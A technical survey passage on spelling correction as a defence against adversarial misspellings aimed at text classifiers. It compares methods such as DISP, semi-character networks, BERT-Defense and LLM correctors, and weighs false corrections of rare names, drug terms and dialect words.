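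Correction may cause such damage on HASOC. Khan and colleagues compared texts by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Correction brought the attacked posts closer to the originals on GermEval but made them less similar on HASOC. The team attributes the HASOC result to the many test words missing from the training vocabulary. The corrector presumably replaced many of these words even though they were correct, and it would do the same in unattacked posts.

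Attack success on HASOC still fell to 9.5%, probably because a yes-or-no label can stay correct even when many words in the post are wrong. Those wrong words would cause more errors if a language model had to translate the post or answer a question about it.

Khan and colleagues suggest using a list of all German words but didn't test it. Such a list would give each misspelling more neighbours with similarity above 0.7 that the corrector could confuse it with. It also wouldn't help with real-word errors. One of the published attacks turns "reicht" ("is enough") into "recht" ("right"), which the corrector would leave alone because any German dictionary contains it.

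### Working through the 0.7 threshold

The paper gives no similarity scores for individual words, but a simpler kind of embedding shows how the threshold behaves. Represent each word by the pairs of neighbouring letters in it, with # for the start and end of the word. If no pair occurs twice in a word, the cosine similarity of two words is

shared pairs / √(pairs in the first word × pairs in the second)

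"Nicht" ("not") consists of the character pairs #n, ni, ic, ch, ht and t#. In one of the attacked HASOC posts it became "nicut", with the pairs #n, ni, ic, cu, ut and t#. The two words share four of their six pairs, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. This is below the threshold of 0.7, so the corrector misses the error, and losing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Suppose that the training set contains "moderator" but not "moderatorin", the word for a female presenter. "Moderator" has 10 pairs, "moderatorin" has 12, and they share 9. Their similarity is 9/√120, or 0.82, so the corrector replaces the correctly spelled "moderatorin" with "moderator" and changes the sex of the person.

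Changing the threshold can't fix both errors. At 0.65 the corrector would catch "nicut", but it would still merge "moderatorin" with "moderator" and make other false corrections. At 0.85 it would leave "moderatorin" unchanged but miss "moserator", a misspelling from the same attacked post that scores 0.80 against "moderator". No threshold can catch "moserator" and leave "moderatorin" unchanged, because the valid word scores higher than the misspelling.

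The cause is word length. One wrong letter changes two pairs, which is a large share of the pairs in a short word but a small share in a long one. The table gives the similarity between a word of n letters and the same word after one interior edit, again assuming that no pair repeats.

| Edit | Similarity | Shortest word that reaches 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter added | n / √((n + 1)(n + 2)) | 4 letters |
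| Letter deleted | (n − 1) / √(n(n + 1)) | 5 letters |
| Letter replaced | (n − 1) / (n + 1) | 6 letters |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | (n − 2) / (n + 1) | 9 letters |

A corrector with these embeddings would miss every swap of interior letters in a word of eight letters or fewer. But it would replace any feminine form in "-in" that is missing from the vocabulary with the masculine form, if the masculine form is in the vocabulary and has at least five letters.

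Spelling-based embeddings can also put opposites close together. The German words "schuldig" (guilty) and "unschuldig" (innocent) have a letter-pair similarity of 0.80. If only "schuldig" is in the training set, the corrector changes "unschuldig" to "schuldig".

Edit distance does better on the first three examples. "Nicut" and "moserator" are each one edit from the intended word, while "moderatorin" is two edits from "moderator", so a limit of one edit corrects the first two and leaves the third alone. A limit of two, which many correctors use, would again change "moderatorin" to "moderator". The network that Khan and colleagues trained would give different scores from letter pairs, and may well handle swaps better. But a single threshold can get both words right only if it separates "moserator" from "moderatorin", and the training pairs contained nothing that would teach the network to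 score them differently. An operator can check this by scoring samples of real misspellings and valid unlisted words and measuring how much the scores overlap.

### Estimating the missing word from its neighbours

DISP, an earlier defence, uses embeddings of meaning without embedding the misspelling. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*. A BERT model first labels each word as altered or unaltered. A second BERT model then masks each altered word and estimates the embedding of the word that belongs there from the two words on either side. DISP replaces the altered word with the word whose embedding is closest to that estimate, out of two million fastText embeddings.

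The lookup uses a graph that links each embedding to some of its neighbours. It follows these links towards the target, so search time grows with the logarithm of the number of words. Comparing the target with every word, as in the German defence, takes time proportional to the number of words.

DISP tries to replace an altered word with one of similar meaning, which Zhou and colleagues assumed would be enough for the classifier, rather than recover the exact word. When an attack altered "original" in a film review, DISP supplied "imaginative", and the classifier still labelled the review positive.

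The table gives a BERT classifier's accuracy, in per cent, on short film reviews (SST-2, averaging 19 words) and long ones (IMDb, averaging 262 words). For each review, the attacker tried 50 alterations and kept one that changed the prediction, if any did.

| Reviews and edit | No defence | Spelling corrector | DISP | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, unaltered | 92.3 | 91.7 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| Short, letter added | 65.0 | 90.8 | 82.8 | 91.3 |
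| Short, letter deleted | 65.4 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 86.8 |
| Short, letters swapped | 67.7 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 90.6 |
| Long, unaltered | 94.3 | 91.9 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| Long, letter added | 85.9 | 88.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| Long, letter deleted | 86.0 | 87.9 | 93.0 | 87.7 |
| Long, letters swapped | 85.7 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 93.1 |

On short reviews, the ordinary spelling corrector was clearly better than DISP against added and swapped letters. It could use the letters that remained, whereas DISP discards the altered word and relies on only four neighbouring words to replace it. For example, a spelling corrector would have little trouble with the last word of "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", but DISP replaced it with "that", and the classifier labelled the review positive.

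False corrections made the spelling corrector less effective on long reviews, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 2.4 points. On long reviews with added letters, only 4% of the words it flagged were altered, compared with 92% for DISP. DISP found only about half of the altered words, but surprisingly recovered most of the lost accuracy. Perhaps an edit that only just changes a prediction stops working when anything else in the text changes.

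Zhou and colleagues also measured how much accuracy DISP lost through poor replacements. They let DISP find the altered words in short reviews, then replaced those words with the originals. On reviews altered by adding letters, this raised accuracy from 82.8% to 87.7%. Wrong replacements therefore caused about half of the remaining gap to clean accuracy, and faulty detection caused the rest.

Replacing a word with one of similar meaning works less well when the exact wording matters. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, one added letter lowered BERT's accuracy from 85.2% to 11.6%, and DISP raised it only to 58.6%. Even in film reviews, a near-synonym can carry the wrong tone. DISP changed a misspelled "funny" to "silly" in "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", and the classifier's prediction changed to negative.

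DISP can also undo attacks that swap whole words, which a spelling corrector can't detect. On short reviews with random word replacements, accuracy was 77.7% with DISP and 59.9% with the spelling corrector.

### Embeddings that make correction unnecessary

If a misspelling and the intended word have nearly the same embedding, a classifier that works from embeddings doesn't need the misspelling corrected. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) describes Continuous Word2Vec, a method developed at Facebook to build such embeddings.

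The method represents any string by its similarity to each of about 385 index words, chosen to differ from one another in spelling. The similarity is the length of the shorter string divided by the Levenshtein distance between the two, or twice the length if they are identical. If "doctor" is an index word, "doctro" scores 6/2 = 3 on it and "doctor" itself scores 12. A small network learns to predict the scores of neighbouring words from a word's own scores, much as Word2Vec predicts neighbouring words. Its inner layer gives any string a 200-number embedding that reflects both spelling and context.

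For random pairs of dictionary words, the distance between Continuous Word2Vec embeddings had a correlation of 0.77 with Levenshtein distance, compared with 0.05 for fastText. That comparison makes fastText look worse than it is, because most random pairs of words are nothing like each other. When Bhalerao and colleagues misspelled words from Facebook posts using neighbouring keys, the misspelled and correct forms were 23% as far apart as two random words in fastText, and 1.5% as far apart in Continuous Word2Vec. Both methods therefore place misspellings closer to the correct word than a random word would be, and Continuous Word2Vec places them much closer. fastText did better when the misspellings were made by inserting spaces into words.

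They then tested classifiers that detect "engagement bait", posts that ask for likes and comments. The scores below are AUC values, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen bait post above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The clean-up step removes inserted separators and converts look-alike characters.

| Classifier input | Clean-up | Original posts | Altered posts |
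|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous Word2Vec | yes | 0.704 | 0.673 |
| fastText | yes | 0.763 | 0.723 |
| fastText | no | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| BERT | yes | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| BERT | no | 0.713 | 0.612 |

Most of the protection in Bhalerao and colleagues' system came from the clean-up step. They emphasise that their system lost only 0.03 while fastText fell from 0.76 to 0.64, but that fastText classifier had no clean-up step. With the same clean-up, fastText lost 0.04, and it scored higher on altered posts than Continuous Word2Vec did on the originals, even though its embeddings were trained on 5,000 posts, against 40,000 for Continuous Word2Vec. The spelling-aware embeddings lowered accuracy on the original posts by more than they reduced the loss from alterations.

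Continuous Word2Vec also has trouble telling similarly spelled words apart. Bhalerao and colleagues expect "probable" and "provable" to get nearly the same description, because few index words would be closer to one than to the other. They suggest adding strings such as "aaaa" and "bbbb" to the index to register individual letters, but didn't test this. A spelling corrector leaves both words unchanged if both are on its word list.

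Avoiding correction this way requires training the classifier on the new embeddings. Shravan's fixed embeddings must also be in place before training, because they replace a language model's lookup table. In a 124-million-parameter model, the most likely next word piece stayed the same after a typo in 55.5% of 110 prompts with these embeddings, compared with 47.3% with an ordinary table. The difference is only nine prompts and may not hold for larger models.

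Larger embedding models may acquire some of this tolerance without special treatment. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) compared models that match social-media claims with published fact-checks, and found that typos did less harm to newer models derived from large language models, such as SFR-Embedding-Mistral. A likely reason is that their training data contain more social-media text with typos.

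## Using the rest of the sentence to choose a correction

In "Please sign the frm", four listed words are one edit from "frm", and word frequency favours "from". A human reader would choose "form" because it fits the sentence, and a corrector that uses context can make the same choice. It can also catch some real-word errors.

### A network that predicts every word

*Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016) presents a corrector modelled on how people read jumbled words such as "Cmabrigde". It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and how many times each letter appears in between, regardless of order. Pruthi and colleagues based their defence on this design. They used a set of 66 characters, so each word becomes 3 × 66 = 198 numbers.

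"Beuatiful" and "beautiful" have identical descriptions, so swapping inner letters doesn't affect the corrector. "Dwnbeat" differs from "downbeat" only in its count of the letter "o". But "form" and "from" also have identical descriptions, as they did when Sperduti and Moreo sorted the inner letters, so the corrector can tell them apart only from context.

A recurrent network then processes these descriptions one word at a time, updating a set of numbers that summarises the words so far. Pruthi and colleagues ran it through the sentence in both directions, so each prediction uses the words before and after it. At each position, the network scores every word in its reference vocabulary and an "unknown" marker, then outputs whichever scores highest, without calculating an edit distance. It learns to predict the original words from ordinary text that a program has misspelled.

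Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that their network corrected jumbled words better than existing spellcheckers. But Pruthi and colleagues point out that the network was tested only on words in its training vocabulary. On such a test, a network with a vocabulary of only a handful of words could score 100%. A real system also has to handle words outside its vocabulary.

### Three backoffs

Pruthi and colleagues trained a network with a 10,000-word vocabulary on 8,544 film reviews, and tried three backoffs for words it labelled "unknown":

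- Pass-through leaves the word as typed.
- Neutral backoff replaces it with a word such as "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- Background backoff passes it to a second network, trained on 54,000 other film reviews, with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

They then misspelled every word in the test reviews except short words and function words, and measured the word error rate, the percentage of words that were wrong after correction. The last column mixes the four kinds of edit.

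| Corrector | Swap | Drop | Add | Keyboard | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the Deadline | 7.2 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| 78,000 words alone | 6.3 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| 10,000 words, pass-through | 8.5 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| 10,000 words, neutral | 8.7 | 10.9 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 words, then 78,000 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 6.9 |

The two networks together made fewer errors than either did alone. About 5% of the test words never occurred in the smaller network's training text, so it could not restore them, and these words account for roughly half of its errors with pass-through. The larger network had many of these words in its vocabulary but was less accurate on common ones. It had more words to choose between, and they occurred with different frequencies in its training text.

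### Why the most accurate corrector was not the most robust

Pruthi and colleagues next put each corrector in front of a BERT classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker again searched for damaging edits, now against the corrector and classifier together. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the mixed word error rate repeated for comparison.

| Corrector | Word error rate | Sensitivity | Clean | One edit | Two edits |
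|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| After the Deadline | 11.2 | – | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 30.3 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Background | 6.9 | 14.7 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Neutral | 10.6 | 11.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

All the correctors helped far more than retraining BERT on successful attacks, which raised accuracy under one edit to only 47.0%. Surprisingly, the classifier was slightly more accurate under attack with neutral backoff than with background backoff, even though neutral backoff restored fewer words.

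Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the share of an attacker's possible edits that give the classifier distinct inputs after correction. An attacker who can produce many different inputs has more chances to find one that the classifier gets wrong. For a corrector W and altered versions s′₁ to s′ₙ of a sentence s, the formula is

S = E_s [ #u( V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ)) ) / n ]

V converts the corrected text into the classifier's input, #u counts the distinct results, and E_s averages over sentences.

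Suppose an attacker has ten possible misspellings of "beautiful", and the smaller network recognises seven of them. With pass-through, the other three reach BERT as three different strings, which makes four distinct inputs and a sensitivity of 0.4. With neutral backoff, all three become "a", which makes two distinct inputs and a sensitivity of 0.2. With background backoff, the second network might turn the three into "beautiful", "bountiful" and "dutiful", for a sensitivity of 0.3. Background backoff then corrects one more misspelling than neutral backoff, but gives the attacker two wrong words to exploit instead of one.

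The effect was clearer with a simpler classifier that treated all words outside its dictionary as the same unknown word, so passing a misspelling through gave the attacker no extra options. Sensitivity was 13.1% with background backoff and 11.3% with either pass-through or neutral backoff. Under one edit, accuracy was 63.2% with either of those and 59.6% with background backoff, barely above the 58.6% without a corrector.

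Sensitivity is useful for comparing correctors under the same kind of edit, but not for comparing kinds of edit. A corrector that gives the same output for all n edits of a word still scores 1/n, so the minimum score is higher for swaps because a word has far fewer possible swaps than additions. With neutral backoff, sensitivity was 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for added letters. Yet swaps didn't lower BERT's accuracy, while one added letter lowered it from 88.3% to 78.0%.

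### The price of a neutral word

Replacing unknown words with "a" lowered BERT's clean accuracy on film reviews by two points. It did more harm on the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Pruthi and colleagues measured the following accuracies on 200 sentence pairs.

| Corrector | Clean | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 60.0 | 31.0 |
| After the Deadline | 89.9 | 75.8 | 61.6 |
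| Pass-through | 89.0 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Neutral | 84.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

Neutral backoff lowered clean accuracy by five points because it replaced some correctly spelled names. A positive film review usually still reads as positive if the director's name is replaced with "a", but two sentences about different companies can look like paraphrases once both names are replaced.

The best backoff therefore depends on the task and on how common attacks are. On film reviews, neutral backoff scores 1.5 points lower than pass-through on clean text and 7 points higher under a one-edit attack, so it is better if more than about 18% of inputs are attacked. On the sentence pairs, it scores five points lower on clean text and only one point higher under a two-edit attack, so it is better only if more than five-sixths of inputs are attacked. Under a one-edit attack, pass-through is better on the attacked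 pairs too. For a chatbot or a translation system, deleting unknown names would nearly always be unacceptable.

### Keeping several candidates open

Pruthi and colleagues' network outputs one word at each position and discards the alternatives. If a neighbouring word is also misspelled, the network may not have enough context to choose well. *BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) instead keeps a probability for every plausible candidate and revises these probabilities as the rest of the sentence becomes clearer.

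Their program first calculates a version of edit distance from each typed word to the pieces in BERT's tokeniser vocabulary, and converts the distances into probabilities. In the simplest setting, a candidate at distance d gets a weight of e^(−d), and the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. The program hides one position at a time and has BERT predict what belongs there. It then multiplies the two probabilities:

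P(w | typed word, context) ∝ P(w | typed word) × P(w | context)

This is close to the noisy-channel rule, but uses BERT's prediction instead of word frequency. The table shows it applied to "Please sign the frm", with invented context probabilities and only five candidates.

| Candidate | From edit distance | From context | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| form | 0.229 | 0.2 | 98.4% |
| firm | 0.229 | 0.002 | 1.0% |
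| forum | 0.084 | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| farm | 0.229 | 0.0005 | 0.2% |
| from | 0.229 | 0.0001 | 0.05% |

BERT can only make a useful prediction if the surrounding words are intelligible, and they may also be misspelled. So for each neighbouring position, the program gives BERT an average of the candidates' embeddings, weighted by their current probabilities. Better probabilities at one position improve the context for the others. The program revises the probabilities twice as many times as there are positions in the sentence. It also tries several ways of dividing the text into words, so it can repair errors such as "isdriving".

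Keller and colleagues tested how well the program restored 400 sentences, using the Levenshtein distance between the result and the original. Lower is better.

| Alteration | BERT-Defense | pyspellchecker | Pruthi and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring keys | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Misplaced spaces | 2.0 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Jumbled inner letters | 9.9 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| Two random kinds of error | 11.5 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
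| The same, heavier | 22.3 | 20.5 | 21.9 |

BERT-Defense did best when most of the sentence was still readable. With the heaviest errors, its output was further from the original than pyspellchecker's, because it tended to produce a sensible sentence with a different meaning. Pyspellchecker left obvious nonsense, which at least shows that something is wrong. BERT-Defense could change the meaning even when the errors were mild. Given "Two larg dog runnin in some grass", it returned "a large dog running in some grass", replacing the correctly typed "Two" with "a".

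A second version of the program, with rules for particular attacks such as missing vowels, restored sentences about as well as people recruited online. But it took 8 seconds per sentence on a desktop computer, while the network of Pruthi and colleagues took 0.1 seconds. On unaltered sentences, the program made fewer mistakes than that network but slightly more than pyspellchecker. Keller and colleagues measured only restoration, not how much the program would help a classifier.

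Selby, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Embeddings via Distributions*, keep several candidate corrections through classification. Their method takes the ten words closest to the typed word by edit distance and weights each one's embedding by multiplying a distance-based weight by BERT's probability for that word in context. The simplest version draws one embedding from this weighted mixture. The ensemble version draws ten to make ten versions of the sentence, runs the classifier on each and averages the scores.

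Considering several candidate corrections doesn't help when the intended word isn't one of them. In one test sentence, "cios" (chief information officers) had become "ctos". The method gave "cops" and "actors" about 47% each, so the classifier saw some versions of the sentence with each word. The vocabulary apparently didn't include "cios", since "cios" is closer to "ctos" than either of those words is.

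Selby and colleagues tested the method on six language-understanding tasks with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The table gives average scores at two rates of misspelled words. The misspellings are real ones collected from social media.

| Method | Clean | 20% misspelled | 50% misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.831 | 0.713 | 0.526 |
| Nearest word by edit distance | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.652 |
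| One draw from the mixture | 0.821 | 0.776 | 0.714 |
| Ten draws, averaged | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.722 |

Context accounts for most of the improvement over nearest-word correction. Averaging ten draws added less than a point but requires running the classifier ten times. Averaging is also hard to apply to a system that writes free text, because there is no obvious way to average ten written answers.

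All three correctors slightly lowered the clean score, which Selby and colleagues attribute to names, acronyms, slang and rare words. The loss was larger on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the ensemble lowered the clean score from 0.864 to 0.838. Correction also helped less when they trained RoBERTa on text with artificial errors. With 20% of words altered in this way, the ensemble's advantage over no correction fell from 8 points to 3.

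### Language models as correctors

A generative language model can correct a whole sentence by rewriting it. It uses context to choose corrections without needing a separate list of candidates, and its broad training covers many names and technical terms that a short word list would omit.

Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues (2025), in *LMSpell*, compared such models with ordinary spellcheckers in nine languages, not including English. They fine-tuned most of the models on 5,000 pairs of misspelled and correct sentences per language. Their main score, F0.5, combines precision P (the share of changes that were right) with recall R (the share of errors corrected):

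F0.5 = 1.25 P R / (0.25 P + R)

The formula gives more weight to precision than to recall, so false corrections lower the score more than missed errors do. A corrector with P = 0.9 and R = 0.6 scores 0.82, while one with P = 0.6 and R = 0.9 scores 0.64. The table gives the scores for four of the languages as percentages.

| Language | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 270 million | JamSpell | Hunspell | SymSpell |
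|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 87.2 | 69.1 | 47.0 | 36.8 | 18.1 |
| Turkish | 75.5 | 38.1 | 32.6 | 26.9 | 44.2 |
| Sinhala | 62.3 | 58.4 | 36.9 | 35.8 | 0.6 |
| Bulgarian | 48.7 | 33.6 | 42.0 | 11.2 | 13.7 |

The larger model beat every spellchecker in these languages. The small one lost to SymSpell in Turkish and, in Bulgarian, to JamSpell, which also uses neighbouring words. The comparison favours the language models because their training data contained the same kinds of error as the test, while Hunspell and SymSpell had only dictionaries.

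Training greatly improved correction in Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka. Gemma 2 scored 4.1 when Gunathilake and colleagues only prompted it to correct the text, and 82.9 after they trained it on all 510,706 available sentences. The trained model still scored only 58.3 on newspaper text and 31.7 on social media posts from another collection. An operator who wants to correct chat messages therefore needs examples of chat messages for both training and testing.

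Gunathilake and colleagues also report that correction raised the F1 score of a Sinhala sentiment classifier from 0.78 to 0.92. They attribute this to correcting the test text, but their results table shows the gain when only the training text was corrected, and correcting the test text as well added just one point. The experiment is therefore good evidence for cleaning training data, but it only weakly supports correcting the input to a model that has already been trained.

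Prompting without further training works better in languages in which the model is already strong. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-4o corrected 96.0% of spelling errors, a Llama model 94.7% and a DeepSeek model 96.2%. The correction instructions can also be model-generated, as in *Robustness of Prompting*, where a language model produced them from pairs of altered and original questions.

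### Delay

Large models can be too slow for a step that runs before every request. Gunathilake and colleagues' Gemma 2 model took four hours to correct 2,037 Sinhala test sentences on one GPU, or about seven seconds each. A newer GPU and better software would shorten this, but generating a sentence word by word is still much slower than looking up its words.

In *Sandwich Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the delay in correcting Chinese search queries. Models often correct more accurately if they write out their reasoning first, but the search then has to wait. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write a correction, then its reasoning, then a second correction. Part of the training reward depended on the two corrections matching, which pushed the model to give the better correction first. In use, the system stops after the first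 correction.

| Queries | Reasoning first | First correction only |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 20.7% in 1.96 s | 21.3% in 0.47 s |
| Video | 30.1% in 1.14 s | 30.7% in 0.47 s |
| Medical | 36.4% in 1.55 s | 37.4% in 0.92 s |

The percentages are the share of queries corrected exactly. Stopping early accounts for most of the time saved. A model trained to write one correction followed by its reasoning was just as fast but one to two percentage points less accurate. Zhang and colleagues say that even 0.47 seconds is too slow for some search engines, which must answer within milliseconds.

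Accuracy was low partly because the errors were hard to correct. Each query had one wrong, missing or misplaced word, and a short query may not contain enough information to recover a missing word. GPT-4o scored 25.9%, 31.0% and 38.4% on the same three sets.

The training could also encourage false corrections. Every training query contained an error, and the model received no reward for accuracy if it left the query unchanged, so training gave it no incentive to leave correct queries alone. The tests couldn't detect this problem because they contained no correct queries either. An operator who reuses the method should add correct queries to both the training and test sets.

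A specialised model can be much faster. *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries* (2026) describes a six-layer model that corrects a query in under 4 milliseconds on a graphics processor. After correction, its character error rate (edit distance divided by the length of the right query) was 11.6%, compared with 26.0% for SymSpell and 27.2% for a large language model. It tried to correct only 72% of misspelled queries, compared with 99% for the large model. The developers wanted this caution because they judged a false correction worse for users than a missed error. They also keep a file of popular queries with checked corrections, which overrides the model.

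### Rewriting more than the spelling

A spellchecker can replace a word with a wrong one, but a language model can also add, remove and reorder words. Gunathilake and colleagues give an example in which a model inserted the word "public" into an otherwise correct sentence. Some earlier scoring programs compared texts position by position, so one inserted word shifted everything after it and distorted the score. Gunathilake and colleagues' program aligns the sentences first and counts each inserted word as a false correction.

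The models in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* were much less reliable when they changed anything beyond spelling. The reported false insertion rate, apparently the share of a model's changes that were unnecessary, was 6% to 11% for spelling changes, 19% to 31% for replaced verbs and 53% to 62% for added adjectives. The models were asked to correct grammar, which gave them more reason to make such changes than a spelling-only task would have.

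The problem also appears in Chinese tests where spelling was the only task. Chinese spelling errors usually replace one character with another that sounds or looks similar, so the right correction has the same number of characters. *C-LLM* (2024) found that 10% of the sentences GPT-4 corrected had the wrong length, and that 35% of the characters it supplied did not sound like the originals. *A Coin Has Two Sides* (2024) gives an example where GPT-4 rewrote a sentence and added words when it could have replaced one character with a similar one. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

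To limit rewriting, a system can generate several corrections and keep only the changes that most of them share. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reports that this raised F0.5 by up to about ten points on one English test set, without further training. Requiring more agreement removes more doubtful changes. But the model has to correct each input several times, which takes more compute and may add delay.

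Another option is to combine a large model with a small one trained only to correct spelling. *Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check* (2025) uses both models' scores to choose each character as it writes the correction. In one example, the large model left "driver" where the writer meant "driver's licence", and the small model's score led to the right correction. In another, the large model's score prevented an error that the small model would have introduced.

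An operator can also compare the model's output with the original text and undo any change of more than one or two character edits per word. This would block inserted adjectives and rewritten sentences, but it would undo some correct repairs to badly misspelled words. It would not stop the model from changing an unfamiliar surname into a common one that differs by one letter.

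## Keeping legitimate rare words unchanged

The risk of false correction varies among words missing from the reference vocabulary. "Dolutegravir", an HIV drug, is missing from most general word lists, but no common word is within two edits of it, so a corrector limited to two edits leaves it unchanged. Short names are at greater risk. The Welsh names "Seren" and "Osian", for example, are each one edit from a common word ("seven" and "Asian").

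General word lists often lack these kinds of word:

- Personal and place names, which are too numerous for any list.
- Drug and chemical names. Manufacturers invent brand names such as "Veozah", and a list made before the launch can't contain them.
- Dialect and slang words, such as "bae" for a partner.
- Loanwords, such as "Shri", a title of respect in Indian English.
- New coinages, including the names of memes and products.
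- Product codes and program identifiers. The web protocol HTTP has a header named "Referer", and a program that asks for "Referrer", the correct English spelling, won't find it.

### How often correct drug names look like errors

Lu, McConeghy and colleagues tested spelling checkers on drug names from nursing-home records in *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026). They added nearly 56,000 correct drug names to pyspellchecker's dictionary, then tested it on names not on that list. It flagged about 70% of the 1,157 correctly spelled names in the test as errors.

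Lu and colleagues also trained a BERT model, BERTDrug, on real drug names and artificial misspellings to judge whether a name looks correctly spelled. The shares of correct names in the table are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Checker | Correct generic names flagged | Correct brand names flagged | Misspelled names caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyspellchecker | 62% | 75% | 99.6% |
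| BERTDrug | 18% | 35% | 71.2% |

BERTDrug raised far fewer false alarms than the dictionary but missed more than a quarter of the misspellings. Both found brand names harder than generic names. Generic names share endings such as "-statin", which a model can learn, while brand names such as "Xeljanz" contain letter sequences that look like typing errors.

These are flagging rates, which set an upper limit on false corrections because a flagged name changes only if the corrector finds a replacement. Lu and colleagues warn that false alarms in a fully automatic system can lead to unnecessary corrections and so create new medication errors.

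In *Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of Consumer-Generated Content on Health Care* (2015), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues ran Google's spellchecker on 150 forum posts about the antidepressant Zoloft. It made 271 changes, 40 of which (15%) were inappropriate. Of the 58 changes that involved a medical term, 8 were inappropriate, including one that turned "I'm no chemist" into "I'm no chemistry".

Some of those 40 changes were probably bad repairs of real errors rather than false corrections. *An efficient prototype method to identify and correct misspellings in clinical text* reports both kinds of mistake for a program that looks for misspellings of chosen terms in medical notes. Of the program's 29 wrong findings, 12 were other words spelled correctly and 12 were misspellings of other words.

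### Whose names and dialects the corrector changes

In 2024 a British campaign, I Am Not A Typo, checked every name given to at least three babies born in England and Wales in 2021 against Microsoft's English (UK) dictionary. The dictionary rejected 5,492 of the 13,532 names, or 41%, according to Creative Moment's *'I Am Not A Typo' calls for tech giants to correct autocorrect*. For names from 2023, MadeForMums reports that it rejected 39% of girls' names and 46% of boys' names.

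The share of children affected is much smaller, because these figures count each name once and most rejected names are rare. Cambrian News reports that the dictionary rejected seven of the 100 most common names for Welsh girls. But it rejected "Esmae", which parents had chosen 2,328 times in five years, while accepting "Nigel", which they had chosen 36 times.

The campaign's examples of rejected names are often Irish, Welsh, African or Asian, but it published no rejection rate for each community. The test may exaggerate the problem for Irish names. The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024) notes that the official records leave out accents, so the campaign tested "Aine" where a family may write "Áine".

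A spelling corrector can replace a name it rejects with a different one. Dyal-Chand (2021), in *Autocorrecting for Whiteness*, tested phones, computers and applications and found that they changed "Ayaan" to "Susan" and "Aziza" to "Alicia". The study was qualitative, so it shows a bias towards English names but does not measure its size. Microsoft has since added hundreds of Welsh, Scottish, Irish, Eastern European, African and Asian names to its dictionary, which suggests that much of the problem came from the choice of word list.

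Dialects raise a harder problem, because a whole message may consist of words that the list lacks. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (2019), which describes Google's phone keyboard, reports that many Arabic speakers found it handled most of their chat messages wrongly. They wrote in local varieties of Arabic, while the corrector was designed for Modern Standard Arabic. Some users in this position turn correction off. When a hidden corrector processes text before it reaches a language model, users cannot turn it off unless the operator adds that option.

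Language models may also standardise dialect when they correct text, but the evidence is indirect. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) compared the features of users' messages with those of ChatGPT's replies. The replies retained distinctive African American words 4% of the time and borrowed words from Indian English 14% of the time, compared with over 90% for some features of standard English. However, ChatGPT has little reason to repeat a user's slang in a reply, and the standard features include verb endings that nearly any English text contains. A fair test would count the valid words the model changes when asked to correct dialect text.

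### The break-even condition

Whether a corrector repairs more words than it damages depends on four quantities:

- t is the share of words that are misspelled.
- r is the share of misspelled words that the corrector repairs.
- u is the share of words that are legitimate but missing from the reference vocabulary.
- f is the share of those legitimate words that the corrector alters.

In a text of N words, the corrector repairs N·t·r words and damages N·u·f. It does more good than harm, counted in words, when

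t × r > u × f

or equivalently when t > u × f / r. Suppose that u = 5%, f = 40% and r = 80%. In 1,000 words there are then 50 legitimate unknown words, and the corrector alters 20 of them. To repair more than 20 words at a rate of 80%, it needs more than 25 misspelled ones, so more than 2.5% of words must be misspelled.

Dividing by u gives t/u > f/r, which we can use to compare two checkers on the same text. If a corrector replaced every drug name its checker flagged, and always restored the misspelled ones correctly, f/r would be 0.70/0.996, or 0.70, with pyspellchecker and 0.28/0.71, or 0.39, with BERTDrug. To fix more names than it damaged, the corrector would need more than 70 misspelled names for every 100 correct unlisted ones with pyspellchecker, and more than 39 with BERTDrug. BERTDrug is therefore the better choice for automatic correction, even though it misses many more errors.

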